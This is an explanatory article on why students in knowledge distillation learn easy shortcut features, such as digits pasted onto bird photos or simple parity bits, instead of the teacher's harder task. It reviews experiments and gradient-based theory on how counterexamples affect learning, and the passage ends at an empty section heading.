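# Shortcut features and the failure to learn harder tasks in knowledge distillation

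## Distillation, shortcut features and hard tasks

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and accurate, while the student is small enough to run on a phone or laptop. The student learns from the teacher's outputs on a set of inputs called the distillation dataset. A known weakness of the method is that if an easy clue in this dataset always agrees with the teacher's answer, the student can learn the clue instead of the skill it was meant to learn from the teacher, and still match the teacher's answers on the whole dataset.

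Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and standard form, building on earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. One of their experiments shows why people expected so much of distillation. They trained a large network (the teacher) on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and then trained a smaller network (the student) to match its outputs on a dataset from which they had removed every 3. After they corrected a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6 per cent of the 3s in the test set. The teacher's outputs on the other digits had given the student enough information to recognise 3s.

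Wu, Lubana and colleagues, in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, doubt that students generally inherit the teacher's way of solving the problem, though that result may suggest it. They cite earlier findings that students seldom make the same errors as their teachers. They also insist on keeping the distillation dataset separate from the teacher's training data. People who download a trained teacher rarely have its training data, and the dataset they use instead is often smaller and narrower. In a narrow dataset, several different properties of the input may each be enough to predict the teacher's answer.

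### Birds with digits in the corner

*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (Chormai, Müller and Montavon, 2026) gives a simple example of this. The experiment uses photographs of five kinds of wading bird (spoonbill, flamingo, crane, limpkin and bustard) with a handwritten digit pasted into a corner. In the distillation dataset the digit matches the species: 0 goes with spoonbill, 1 with flamingo, and so on. The teacher learned from ordinary photographs, and its output changes when the bird changes but hardly at all when the digit does. The student starts from scratch and may learn to respond almost entirely to the digit instead.

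Recognising the species from the bird itself is the hard task that the student is meant to learn from the teacher. The digit is a shortcut feature, an easily learned property that predicts the right answer in the distillation dataset but not in general. A property is a shortcut only in comparison with another property. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) includes this comparison in its formal definition, which depends on how a model performs when two features conflict.

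### Output matching and temperature

For each input, a classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Writing $v_i$ for the teacher's logit for class $i$, the teacher's probabilities are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, which equals 1 in ordinary use. In an invented example with only three species, the teacher's logits for a photograph are 6 for flamingo, 3 for spoonbill and 0 for crane. The student's targets depend on the temperature as follows.

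| Temperature | Flamingo | Spoonbill | Crane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| 10 | 0.437 | 0.324 | 0.240 |

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the classes. At a temperature of 1, the target is close to a bare label, "flamingo". At 3, it also shows that this bird looks more like a spoonbill than a crane, and at 10 the probabilities of the three classes start to converge. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a BMW, which a classifier is very unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck, but still many times more likely to mistake for a garbage truck than for a carrot. The ratios between the probabilities of wrong answers contain much of what the teacher has learned about similarity, and raising the temperature makes those probabilities large enough to matter in training.

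The student has logits $z_i$ of its own, and the same formula with the same temperature gives its probabilities $q_i$. Output matching trains the student to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{distill}}}\left[\sum_i p_i(x)\,\log\frac{p_i(x)}{q_i(x)}\right],$$

an average over the distillation dataset $D_{\text{distill}}$. The sum inside the brackets is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another; it is zero exactly when the two coincide. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

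The derivative of the loss for one example with respect to a student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. At high temperature, with $N$ classes and both sets of logits shifted to average zero, this is approximately $(z_i - v_i)/(NT^2)$, so output matching becomes logit matching. Hinton and colleagues got better results by adding a second, lightly weighted loss on the correct labels. Because the distillation gradient shrinks roughly as $1/T^2$, they multiplied the distillation loss by $T^2$ to keep the two losses in balance when the temperature changes. Wu and colleagues drop the label loss to isolate the effect of imitation. From here on, "output matching" means training on the distillation loss alone.

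The expression $(q_i - p_i)/T$ depends only on the two models' outputs, not on how either model computed them. A student that has learned "1 means flamingo" therefore does well on this loss whenever the digit is reliable.

A student that reads only the digit cannot match the teacher perfectly. Two flamingo photographs carry the same digit, but the teacher's targets for them differ slightly because one bird looks more like a spoonbill. Such a student can at best predict the average target for each species, and the remaining loss provides a training signal about the bird. This signal is probably weak at a temperature of 1, since Hinton and colleagues note that probabilities so close to zero have very little influence on the loss, but a higher temperature strengthens it. Soft targets might therefore help the student learn to recognize the birds even when every photograph has a matching digit,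 but the output-matching students that Chormai and colleagues trained did badly in that condition.

### What makes one feature easier than another

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) defines a feature as the result of applying some function to the input. The value of the digit and the species of the bird are both features of the photograph. One feature can be harder than another in several overlapping senses: it may need a deeper or wider network, more training updates, or more data before the network generalises. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network on strings of 32 bits to report two features through separate outputs: the value of a single bit, and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned the first feature almost at once and the second much later, but it reached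 perfect test accuracy on both. A network can therefore learn a hard feature alongside an easy one when the training loss depends on each separately, whereas in distillation with a reliable shortcut, predicting from the shortcut alone removes nearly all of the loss.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets in which they could set the two independently, and found that a network could come to rely on a more available feature even when it was less predictive. A feature became more available when its scale increased or, in images, when the object carrying it covered more pixels. Linear models showed little of this preference for available features, but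 a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it.

The pasted digit covers 56 by 56 pixels of a 224 by 224 image, or one sixteenth of its area, so area alone does not explain the failure to learn the birds. The digit always appears in the same place at the same scale, while the birds vary in pose, distance, lighting and background. A network can therefore tell a 0 from a 1 with a much simpler computation than it needs to tell a limpkin from a bustard.

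### Simplicity bias

Networks tend to learn the easier of two useful features first and often keep relying on it, a tendency called simplicity bias. Hermann and Lampinen gave an early demonstration in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). They trained networks on generated images of coloured, textured shapes in which two properties, such as colour and shape, predicted the label equally well. They then tested how accurately a linear classifier could recover each property from the network's internal activations. Colour was always much easier to recover than shape, and shape was always much easier than texture. The ranking was the same in the randomly initialised network before training. In a further experiment with bit strings, the network relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80 per cent of the time than on a hard one that matched it 90 per cent of the time.

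Neural networks can prefer simple features so strongly that they ignore complex ones that are equally predictive. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler when the boundary needed to separate the classes had fewer straight pieces. They trained networks on images that stacked an MNIST digit on top of a small photograph of a car or truck. Either half alone was enough to predict the class perfectly. The trained networks relied only on the digit, and replacing the vehicle with one from the other class left their output essentially unchanged.

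Part of the explanation is gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss. The mathematics is simplest for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, restate the classical result that such a network, starting from small random parameters, learns the components of the task one at a time, strongest first, with a plateau before each. The time to leave a plateau is proportional to $1/s$, where $s$ is the strength of the next component. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove something similar for a nonlinear network. In their model, the correct label depends on whether two bits differ, and a third bit nearly always agrees with the label. The network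 learns the third bit first, and exponentially fast. When that bit is almost perfectly reliable, its growth suppresses learning of the two-bit rule, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the rule on its own.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines how the amount of training data affects which features a network learns. It treats training as a search for the model that minimises the total bits needed to describe both the model and the labels given the model. Under this theory, a network relies on a simple feature, one it can learn from few samples, while data are scarce. It switches to a complex feature only when the better predictions save more bits in describing the labels than the feature adds to the description of the model. On images of coloured digits, the dataset sizes at which the theory predicted a switch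 correlated at 0.976 with those at which real networks switched.

Simplicity bias does not hold in every case. Dragutinović and colleagues show that Muon, a newer training procedure, learns features together rather than one after another, at least in simplified settings. They trained networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel whose position gave away the class. Here the shape of the digit is the hard feature and the pixel is the shortcut, whereas in the flamingo pictures the digit is the shortcut. When the pixel was faint, networks trained with gradient descent recognised the digits themselves better than those trained with Muon, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, add that the random noise of training on small batches makes Muon learn features one at a time again. Which feature a network learns first therefore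 depends on the training procedure and the strength of the cue as well as on complexity. *Position* (2026) raises the possibility that networks favour patterns because they recur often in the data, not because they are simple, and that simple patterns happen to recur often. The two explanations predict the same outcome for a digit that appears in nearly the same form in every picture of a flamingo.

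### Telling a bird reader from a digit reader

Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out examples, which they set aside before training. This check fails with the birds because the held-out photographs come from the same collection. Their digits also match the species, so a student that reads digits can score as well as one that recognises birds. Adding more photographs of the same kind does not help. Measuring how often the student agrees with the teacher does not help either. The digit always matches the species and the teacher is nearly always right, so a student that reads digits would nearly always agree with the teacher.

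The tester has to break the link between the digit and the bird species. In a randomised-shortcut test, the tester assigns the digits at random, so that only the hard task predicts the answer. A student that reads only the digit then scores at chance, which is 20 per cent with five species. In a flip test, the tester switches the digit from the right answer to a wrong one and measures how much performance drops. The same student then scores zero.

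The same break can occur inside the distillation dataset. The shortcut rate, $\rho$, is the share of distillation examples in which the shortcut is set to agree with the right answer; in the rest it is absent or random. If $\rho$ is 50 per cent and the other photographs have no digit, a digit agrees with the bird in half the dataset. If the others have random digits, one in five agrees by chance and the total is 60 per cent. A counterexample is an example in which the shortcut doesn't help. It is neutral if the shortcut is absent, as in a flamingo photograph with an empty corner, and conflicting if the shortcut points to a wrong answer, as in a flamingo photograph with the spoonbill's 0.

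A student trained on such data can have one of three problems. In total failure, it does no better than chance on the hard task once the shortcut is uninformative, even after using its full training budget. In delayed learning, it learns the hard task, but the shortcut increases the number of training steps it needs. When the hard feature is learned but unused, it can be read from the student's internal representation, but the student's answers follow the shortcut. Wu and colleagues observed total failure and delayed learning with bit strings, depending on whether any counterexamples were present.

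The third is the hardest to establish, and it matters for repair. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that Deep Feature Reweighting, a popular remedy, assumes that the network has learned both features but relies on the wrong one, and that this assumption so far lacks theoretical justification. The evidence from Hermann and Lampinen is mixed. Unused features in their images often remained partly recoverable from the network's activations, but the hard feature in their bit strings was reliably recoverable only when the network was also using it. Recovering a feature also does not prove that the network learned it during training, since in their experiments a linear classifier could read colour perfectly from some layers of an untrained network.

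## When the student never learns the hard task, and when it only learns it late

A student that cannot learn the hard task can look the same when training stops as one that only needs more time. Telling them apart requires knowing exactly what the hard task is and controlling how often the shortcut accompanies it. Wu and colleagues did both by distilling on artificial bit strings. They trained a teacher on the hard task alone, added a shortcut to a chosen share of the distillation examples, and counted the training steps each student needed before it could answer correctly without the shortcut.

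### A hard task made of bits

The task is based on parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of 1s. If three bits are random, someone who knows two of them still has to guess the parity, because the third can change the answer. A network that has found two of the three relevant bits is therefore no more accurate than one that has found none.

Each input has three parts. The hard bits are the longest string, and each of several hard tasks is to compute the parity of its own small set of positions in that string. The control bits determine which hard task gives the correct answer for the input. The simple bits are a short separate string whose parity is the shortcut. Wu and colleagues illustrate a version with eight hard bits, two simple bits and three hard tasks that each use three of the eight hard positions.

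In an invented input of that size, task 1 might use positions 1, 5 and 6, task 2 positions 2, 4 and 7, and task 3 positions 3, 4 and 8.

| Part of the input | Bits | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Control bits | 0 1 0 | Task 2 counts |
| Hard bits | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 | Positions 2, 4 and 7 hold 0, 1 and 1, so the answer is "even" |
| Simple bits | 1 1 | Their parity is also even, so the shortcut agrees |

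If the control bits were 1 0 0, task 1 would determine the answer instead. Positions 1, 5 and 6 hold 1, 0 and 0, so the same hard bits would give "odd". If the input kept the original control bits but the simple bits were 0 1, the shortcut would give "odd" while the right answer was "even", and the input would be a conflicting counterexample.

A student needs only the parity of two bits in fixed positions to use the shortcut. To do the hard task, it has to find the right three of eight positions, out of 56 possible choices, for each setting of the control bits. Wu and colleagues varied the difference in difficulty by adding more hard tasks, which makes the hard part harder without changing the shortcut.

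The teacher's training data contained no useful simple bits, so relying on them would not have helped it predict the answer. Wu and colleagues varied the shortcut rate in the distillation dataset up to 100 per cent. In the remaining examples, only the hard task predicted the answer. They do not specify in the main text whether the simple bits in those examples were blank or random, so the examples may have been neutral or may have conflicted with the shortcut.

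Soft targets probably gave these students less help than they can give with birds. A parity task has only two possible answers, so the teacher's output can add only a degree of confidence to the label. A teacher that has mastered parity is likely to be about equally confident on every input.

### Never, or only later

Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of student on this data, a multilayer perceptron (a network of fully connected layers) and a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) used as a classifier. They trained a separate student for each condition and evaluated it with a randomised-shortcut test. A student that reads only the simple bits scores 50 per cent on this test.

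A student that had learned the hard task but still answered from the simple bits would also score 50 per cent on this test, because those bits are wrong half the time. High accuracy therefore means that the student has learned the hard task and uses it when the shortcut gives a different answer.

Both kinds of student learned the hard task at every shortcut rate Wu and colleagues tried except 100 per cent, where neither did. At the lower rates, students needed more steps to reach a given accuracy when the shortcut rate was higher, or when the rate was the same but there were more hard tasks.

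Students learned the hard task when some of the examples lacked the shortcut, but not when 100 per cent of them contained it. The students had the same design in both cases, and their teachers were trained in the same way, so the difference came from the data rather than from the student's size or the teacher's quality. One of the hypotheses that Wu and colleagues started from was that output matching transfers only the simplest mechanisms. Taken literally, this is too strong, because their students learned the harder mechanism when some of the distillation examples required it.

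"Never" here means within a fixed amount of training. Wu and colleagues recorded when a student crossed each accuracy threshold and marked the thresholds it did not reach. A student that needed twice the available steps gets the same mark as one that would have failed however long it trained. When discussing other training losses, they acknowledge that they stopped every run after a fixed number of epochs (passes through the dataset) and that some accuracies might have kept rising. They also cite earlier evidence that distillation works better with very long training.

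The results therefore have two possible explanations. The delay may grow with the shortcut rate until, at 100 per cent, it exceeds the training budget. Alternatively, the 100 per cent case may differ in kind, because the student can get every example right without learning the hard task. Step counts alone cannot settle which is correct, because in both cases the student would reach the threshold later as the shortcut rate rises and fail to reach it within the budget at 100 per cent.

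"Always" needs a similar qualification, because it applies only to the shortcut rates that Wu and colleagues tried. At a rate of 99.9 per cent, one example in a thousand lacks the shortcut. A student might well learn the hard task from so few examples, but this could take longer than anyone is willing to train. For a developer with a fixed budget, a student that would learn the task only after the budget ran out is no more useful than one that would never learn it.

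### When a student has the teacher's mechanism

The parity students make it easy to tell whether the student has taken over the teacher's way of answering. In most data it is harder, and Wu and colleagues propose a definition that applies generally. They imagine that some process generates each input from a list of underlying variables, which they call latents and write as $z$. For the bird photographs the latents would include the species, the digit, the pose and the background. A function $g$ turns the latents into the input, and the model $f$, with parameters $\theta$, turns the input into an answer. Let $I$ be a set of latents and $z_I$ their values. The model uses mechanism $I$ on an example if

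$$f(g(z');\theta) = f(g(z);\theta) \quad \text{for all } z' \text{ with } z'_I = z_I.$$

The model's answer stays the same as long as the latents in $I$ are fixed, whatever else changes. A student that relies only on the pasted digit uses the mechanism {digit}, so changing the bird, its pose or the lake behind it does not change the student's answer. Ideally, the teacher uses the mechanism {species}.

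If holding the digit fixed is enough to fix the answer, then holding both the digit and the species fixed is enough too, so under this definition the digit reader also counts as using {digit, species}. A student can therefore "use" a set containing the species without being able to recognise a bird, and only the smallest set that satisfies the condition is informative.

The condition also applies to each example separately. The same student may use {species} on a photograph with an empty corner and {digit} on a photograph with a digit in it. A single accuracy figure for a test set containing both kinds of photograph would not show this difference.

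Using this definition, Wu and colleagues count knowledge as successfully transferred when the student and teacher give the same outputs on systematically altered versions of the data, such as a flamingo photograph with a new background or a different digit. They also borrow the term "mechanistically similar" from earlier work by Lubana and colleagues to describe two models whose predictions are unaffected by the same set of changes. A student can be mechanistically similar to its teacher without matching its outputs. For example, a mediocre student that ignores the digit but often confuses cranes with limpkins is unaffected by the same changes as the teacher, yet its outputs differ from the teacher's on many photographs.

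Both standards concern only behaviour, so two networks can meet them while computing their answers in different ways. Wu and colleagues suggest that further work look for the circuits that carry out each mechanism. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, study how the internal computations change when a student learns from a teacher.

Agreement between the student and teacher on the distillation dataset cannot establish transfer in either sense. Wu and colleagues support this with results from representation learning theory showing that two models can produce the same outputs on a dataset without relying on the same underlying variables.

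Even when transfer succeeds, the student may not have learned the hard task. If the teacher relies on a shortcut, a student that copies it faithfully will too.

### Photographs, clothes and a box

That situation arose in the second experiment by Wu and colleagues. They joined photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, to pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, also in ten classes. The class numbers matched, so an aeroplane always came with a T-shirt and a car with trousers. They also overwrote a box-shaped patch of each photograph with random pixels, placing the box according to the class. Recognising the photograph is the hard task, and the clothing and the position of the box are both possible shortcuts.

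Each dataset contained one or more of the photograph, the clothing and the box, which gives seven possible datasets. Wu and colleagues trained a teacher on each dataset and distilled each teacher using each dataset, for 49 pairings. They ran each pairing with three random seeds and tested every student on all seven kinds of test data. Teacher and student were both ResNet-18 networks, a standard design for image recognition, so the student was as large as its teacher.

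With output matching, students reached higher maximum accuracy on test sets that contained clothing or a box than on photographs alone. When the box was in both the teacher's data and the distillation dataset, the students learned it to nearly 100 per cent accuracy and neglected the photograph. They also ignored the clothing, which would have been a shortcut if the photograph had been the only other feature.

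Wu and colleagues expected this result because the teachers in those pairings already preferred the box. They define the transfer as a success, since teacher and student both followed the box. The result would still disappoint anyone who wanted a student that recognises aeroplanes, but the problem was already in the teacher before distillation began. The parity experiment is better evidence of a fault in distillation itself, because its teacher had learned the hard task and had no shortcut to pass on.

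In one case, a student learned to classify by the clothing instead of the box, even though clothing was new to it and its teacher did not use it. The distillation dataset contained both cues, so the teacher could use the box to give correct answers, and the student could learn to associate those answers with particular items of clothing. Output matching can thus give a student a mechanism its teacher never had. More generally, Wu and colleagues found that teacher and student may use entirely different mechanisms when their datasets differ. This difference sometimes helped, and students overcame the preference for simple cues most often when the distillation dataset lacked the exact shortcut in the teacher's data.

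The image experiment cannot show a delay like the one seen with parity, because each of its seven datasets either includes a cue or leaves it out. The parity data are therefore the only evidence for the contrast between never learning the hard task and learning it late.

This evidence comes from a narrow set of tasks. Bits and collages are useful because the experimenter knows every relevant feature, but real datasets have many partial shortcuts of varying strength, and few real tasks are as unforgiving as parity. Wu and colleagues warn that the effects depend on the type of data and the dataset, and that their results "should not be considered general". The work grew out of Cindy Wu's master's dissertation and appeared at a 2023 workshop on neural representations, first under the title *What Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*. The final version was published in the workshop's proceedings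 in 2024.

### Does the contrast hold for photographs?

The bird experiment by Chormai and colleagues is the closest later test, though it is not a replication. They used three teacher-student pairs, with teachers already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. The teachers scored between 97.2 and 99.6 per cent on the birds even when the digits were random. For each pair, they distilled with matching digits in none, half or all of the photographs, then tested the student with random digits. The students trained by output matching had the following accuracies, in per cent, averaged over three runs:

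| Teacher and student | No digits | Digits in half | Digits in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 to a smaller ResNet18 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 |
| WideResNet101 to MobileNetV4 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 |
| ViT-B/16 to EfficientFormerV2 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 |

The EfficientFormerV2 student trained with digits in every photograph scored only 4 points above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The standard error may be as large as 2.3 points, so this student may have learned nothing about the hard task. The small ResNet18 clearly did better, scoring 45.6 per cent, a little over a third of the way from guessing to the accuracy it reached without digits. A student can therefore learn something about the hard task even when every example contains the shortcut.

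Two differences from the parity experiment could explain this. First, a student can learn something useful about birds, such as that flamingos are pink, without telling all five species apart, whereas it gains nothing from finding two of three parity bits. Second, the teacher's soft targets vary from one flamingo to the next. Chormai and colleagues did not test either explanation.

They also gave their students an advantage that a developer would seldom have. They decided when to stop training by checking accuracy on held-out photographs with random digits, and so kept the version of each student that performed best without the shortcut. They call this a kind of "oracle" selection. A developer who does not suspect that the digits are a shortcut would not have such photographs and would probably end up with a worse student.

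Even the small ResNet18 student relied mostly on the digits when every training photograph had one. Chormai and colleagues mapped the student's internal representation of the test photographs in two dimensions, and the photographs grouped mainly by digit rather than by bird. When they covered or replaced one part of the photograph at a time, changing the corner with the digit affected the student's answer most.

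The middle column is more useful for comparing students that never learn the hard task with those that learn it late, because half of its distillation examples were neutral counterexamples. All three students did far better than when every photograph contained a digit, which fits the parity result. They still scored 7 to 27 percentage points lower than students that had never seen a digit. Part of that loss may come from students that learned to recognise the birds but stopped doing so whenever a digit appeared.

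In this condition, only half of the test photographs had a digit. A student that recognised birds well in photographs without a digit, but followed the digit whenever there was one, would score about 90 per cent on the plain photographs and 20 per cent on the rest, or 55 per cent overall. MobileNetV4 scored 62.7 per cent. If it did as well on the plain photographs as the student trained without digits, it was right on only about 35 per cent of those with a digit. The same rough estimate gives about 54 per cent for EfficientFormerV2 and 77 per cent for the small ResNet18. If the students did worse on the plain photographs than this assumes, they must have done correspondingly better on the rest.

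MobileNetV4 thus seems to use {species} on some photographs and mostly {digit} on the rest, which is neither total failure nor simple delay. It resembles a student that has learned the hard feature but does not use it, except that MobileNetV4 does use it when the corner is empty. The successful parity students cannot have been switching in this way, because their test always included misleading simple bits. Longer training might have fixed this in MobileNetV4 as well, but Chormai and colleagues trained for at most 100 epochs and reported final accuracies, not the number of steps to reach a threshold.

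They also did not test any shortcut rate between 50 and 100 per cent, so for photographs it remains unknown whether accuracy falls steadily over that range or holds up until the last counterexamples disappear.

An experiment on encrypted internet traffic gives another reason to doubt that a few counterexamples will remove a student's reliance on a shortcut. In *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, Abbasi (2026) planted a shortcut in traffic records. When the shortcut was less than fully reliable, small students relied on it about twice as much as their much larger teacher. Students trained on the labels alone did the same, so the extra reliance in that experiment came from the size of the network, not distillation.

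## Why a few counterexamples decide the outcome

Step counts could not show whether the parity students' failure at a shortcut rate of 100 per cent was a very long delay or a different kind of result. Calculating how much of the distillation loss a student could remove using only the shortcut helps to distinguish the two. If the shortcut were enough to remove all of the loss, learning the hard task would not lower it any further.

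### The lowest loss from the shortcut alone

A student that reads only the shortcut must give the same output to every input with the same shortcut value. Call that output $q_s$ for shortcut value $s$, and let $\bar p_s$ be the average of the teacher's outputs $p(x)$ over the inputs with that value. For the birds, $\bar p_1$ would be the teacher's average answer over all photographs with a 1 in the corner. The student's average loss within the group splits in two:

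$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,q_s)\mid s\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,\bar p_s)\mid s\big]+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p_s\,\|\,q_s).$$

The split works because $\ln(\bar p_{s,i}/q_{s,i})$ is the same for every input in the group, so averaging over the group turns $p_i(x)$ into $\bar p_{s,i}$. The student can change only the last term, which falls to zero when $q_s=\bar p_s$. Averaged over all shortcut values, the lowest loss is therefore

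$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{shortcut}}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p(x)\,\|\,\bar p_{s(x)})\big].$$

This is zero exactly when the teacher's output on the distillation data depends on the shortcut only.

Suppose that a teacher chooses between two equally common answers and is always right and completely certain. Suppose also that the counterexamples have random cues, which the student cannot tell from the others. Half of these agree by luck, so at a shortcut rate of $\rho$ the shortcut is right in a share $a=(1+\rho)/2$ of all examples. The best shortcut-only student gives probability $a$ to the answer that the cue indicates, and its loss is

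$$-a\ln a-(1-a)\ln(1-a).$$

If the cue is visibly missing from the remaining examples, the student can match the teacher perfectly on examples with the cue but can only guess on the rest. Its loss is then $(1-\rho)\ln 2$. The table gives calculated rather than measured values for both losses, in nats (the unit that natural logarithms produce).

| Shortcut rate ρ | Loss if the other cues are random | Loss if the other cues are missing |
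|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.347 |
| 0.9 | 0.199 | 0.069 |
| 0.99 | 0.031 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a rate of 0.99 with random cues, the shortcut alone removes more than 95 per cent of the loss. A student that relied only on the shortcut would therefore have almost the same training curve as one trained at a rate of 1. The conflicting examples make up 0.5 per cent of the data but account for about 84 per cent of the remaining loss. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports a similar split in a simplified theoretical model, where the shortcut raises or lowers the losses of individual examples regardless of how strong the harder feature is.

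### What each example adds to the gradient

At a temperature of 1, the chain rule carries the logit derivative $q_i-p_i$ to every parameter $\theta$ in the student:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_i\big(q_i(x)-p_i(x)\big)\,\frac{\partial z_i(x)}{\partial\theta}\Big].$$

Once the student matches the teacher on an example, that example adds nothing to the gradient of any parameter, including those the student might have used to learn the hard task. If the shortcut fits every example, the student stops learning.

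Counterexamples prevent this. Suppose the teacher is again certain of one of two answers, the shortcut rate is 0.9, and the cue is random in the remaining examples. An untrained student gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so it is off by 0.5 on every example. It learns the shortcut quickly and soon gives 0.95 to the answer the cue indicates. It is then off by 0.05 on the 95 per cent of examples where the cue is right, and by 0.95 on the 5 per cent where the cue is wrong.

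Multiplying each group's share by its error gives 0.0475 for both the agreeing and the conflicting examples. These amounts cancel for the shortcut, because the agreeing examples push towards more reliance on the cue and the conflicting ones towards less, so the shortcut has stopped growing. They add up for the hard task, because giving more weight to the correct rule reduces the error in both groups. The sum is 0.095, or 19 per cent of the initial 0.5, so the hard feature can still grow, but slowly.

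*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) derives the general formula for a two-layer network trained on labels, assuming that one part of the network has already learned the best shortcut-only answer and the rest still gives an output near zero. At a shortcut rate of $\rho$, the gradient for the hard feature falls to $1-\rho^2$ of its value without the shortcut, which is 75 per cent at a rate of 0.5, 19 per cent at 0.9, 2 per cent at 0.99 and zero at 1. If the shortcut feature is visibly missing from the counterexamples, the same reasoning gives $1-\rho$, because only those examples still have any error.

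The number of counterexamples therefore affects the speed of learning. Whether there are any at all affects which solutions fit the data. Suppose that the teacher always gives 0.99 to the right answer, which corresponds to a logit gap of $\ln 99\approx 4.6$ between the two answers. Let $H$ be the part of the student's gap that comes from the hard task and $S$ the part that comes from the shortcut. When the cue agrees, the student matches the teacher if

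$$H+S=4.6.$$

On an agreeing example, the student must satisfy $H+S=4.6$, which allows both $H=4.6$, $S=0$ and $H=0$, $S=4.6$. A conflicting example also requires $H-S=4.6$, and an example with no cue requires $H=4.6$. Adding either condition to the first leaves $H=4.6$, $S=0$ as the only perfect solution. One counterexample in a thousand therefore rules out the shortcut as a perfect fit, though training may still not find the other solution in a reasonable time.

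Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, reached a compatible result for a two-layer linear network trained with squared error. Their hard feature predicts the target up to noise of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, and their shortcut is a copy of the target with added noise of variance $\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$. The best predictor gives the hard feature a share

$$\alpha=\frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

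of the weight. If the hard feature predicts the target exactly and the shortcut is slightly noisy, the hard feature gets all the weight. If both are free of noise, the formula gives zero divided by zero and any split is equally good. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) likewise relates reliance on a shortcut to how much the shortcut varies once the hard feature is known. Counterexamples are the source of that variation.

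### Why parity starts with so little signal

A hard task that fits the data better can still take a very long time to learn if its signal is weak enough. Parity is an extreme case because one hard bit gives no clue to the answer without the others. Some examples therefore push the weight on each hard bit up while others push it down, and the updates nearly cancel. A small signal remains because a randomly initialised nonlinear unit already responds slightly to combinations of bits.

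Qiu and colleagues calculated this starting signal relative to the gradient on bits irrelevant to the answer. For long inputs, adding two bits to a parity divides its signal by roughly the number of bits in the input, so a two-bit parity shortcut starts with a much larger signal than a six-bit hard task. The shortcut's signal is also proportional to the shortcut rate, which doesn't affect the hard task's starting signal. The shortcut hinders learning of the hard task later, after it has removed most of the error.

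They tested this account on a network of 100 hidden units, trained on labels with a continuous supply of new bit strings. They measured how long the network took to learn a hard parity when the parity of fewer bits served as a shortcut. Training time hardly changed until the shortcut was right in about 80 per cent of examples (a shortcut rate of 0.6), then rose steeply. The network still learned the hard parity perfectly when the shortcut was right in 99 per cent of examples (a rate of 0.98).

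The steep rise can occur without a real threshold. With its gradient scaled by $1-\rho^2$, the hard feature keeps 64 per cent of that gradient at a rate of 0.6 and 36 per cent at 0.8, but only 4 per cent at 0.98. Qiu and colleagues suggest two further causes: the shortcut's starting signal exceeds the hard task's only above a certain rate, and a network has more trouble unlearning a very reliable shortcut.

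Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays. Under the theory, a simpler shortcut removes the error earlier, so the gradient for the hard feature is weak for more of the training. Even a shortcut almost as complex as the hard task slowed learning noticeably.

A network trained on an unlimited supply of new examples also keeps seeing new counterexamples, but a real dataset contains a limited number of them. When Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed set of 20,000 bit strings, many runs learned little of the hard parity, and the result depended heavily on the random starting weights. With 40,000 strings, a shortcut that was right more than 90 per cent of the time seriously worsened the final result. They also trained on Waterbirds, a standard collection of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. Networks that started from random weights did not learn to recognise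 the birds at all, even though some pictures had the wrong background. Memorisation is one likely reason for such failures, because a network can memorise its few counterexamples and eliminate its error on them without learning the rule behind them.

Network size may matter too, and students are usually small. Qiu and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the units that have learned the shortcut receive no gradient from the hard task. These units continue to encode the shortcut, so a small network may not have enough other units to learn the hard task.

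### How long the hard feature takes to catch up

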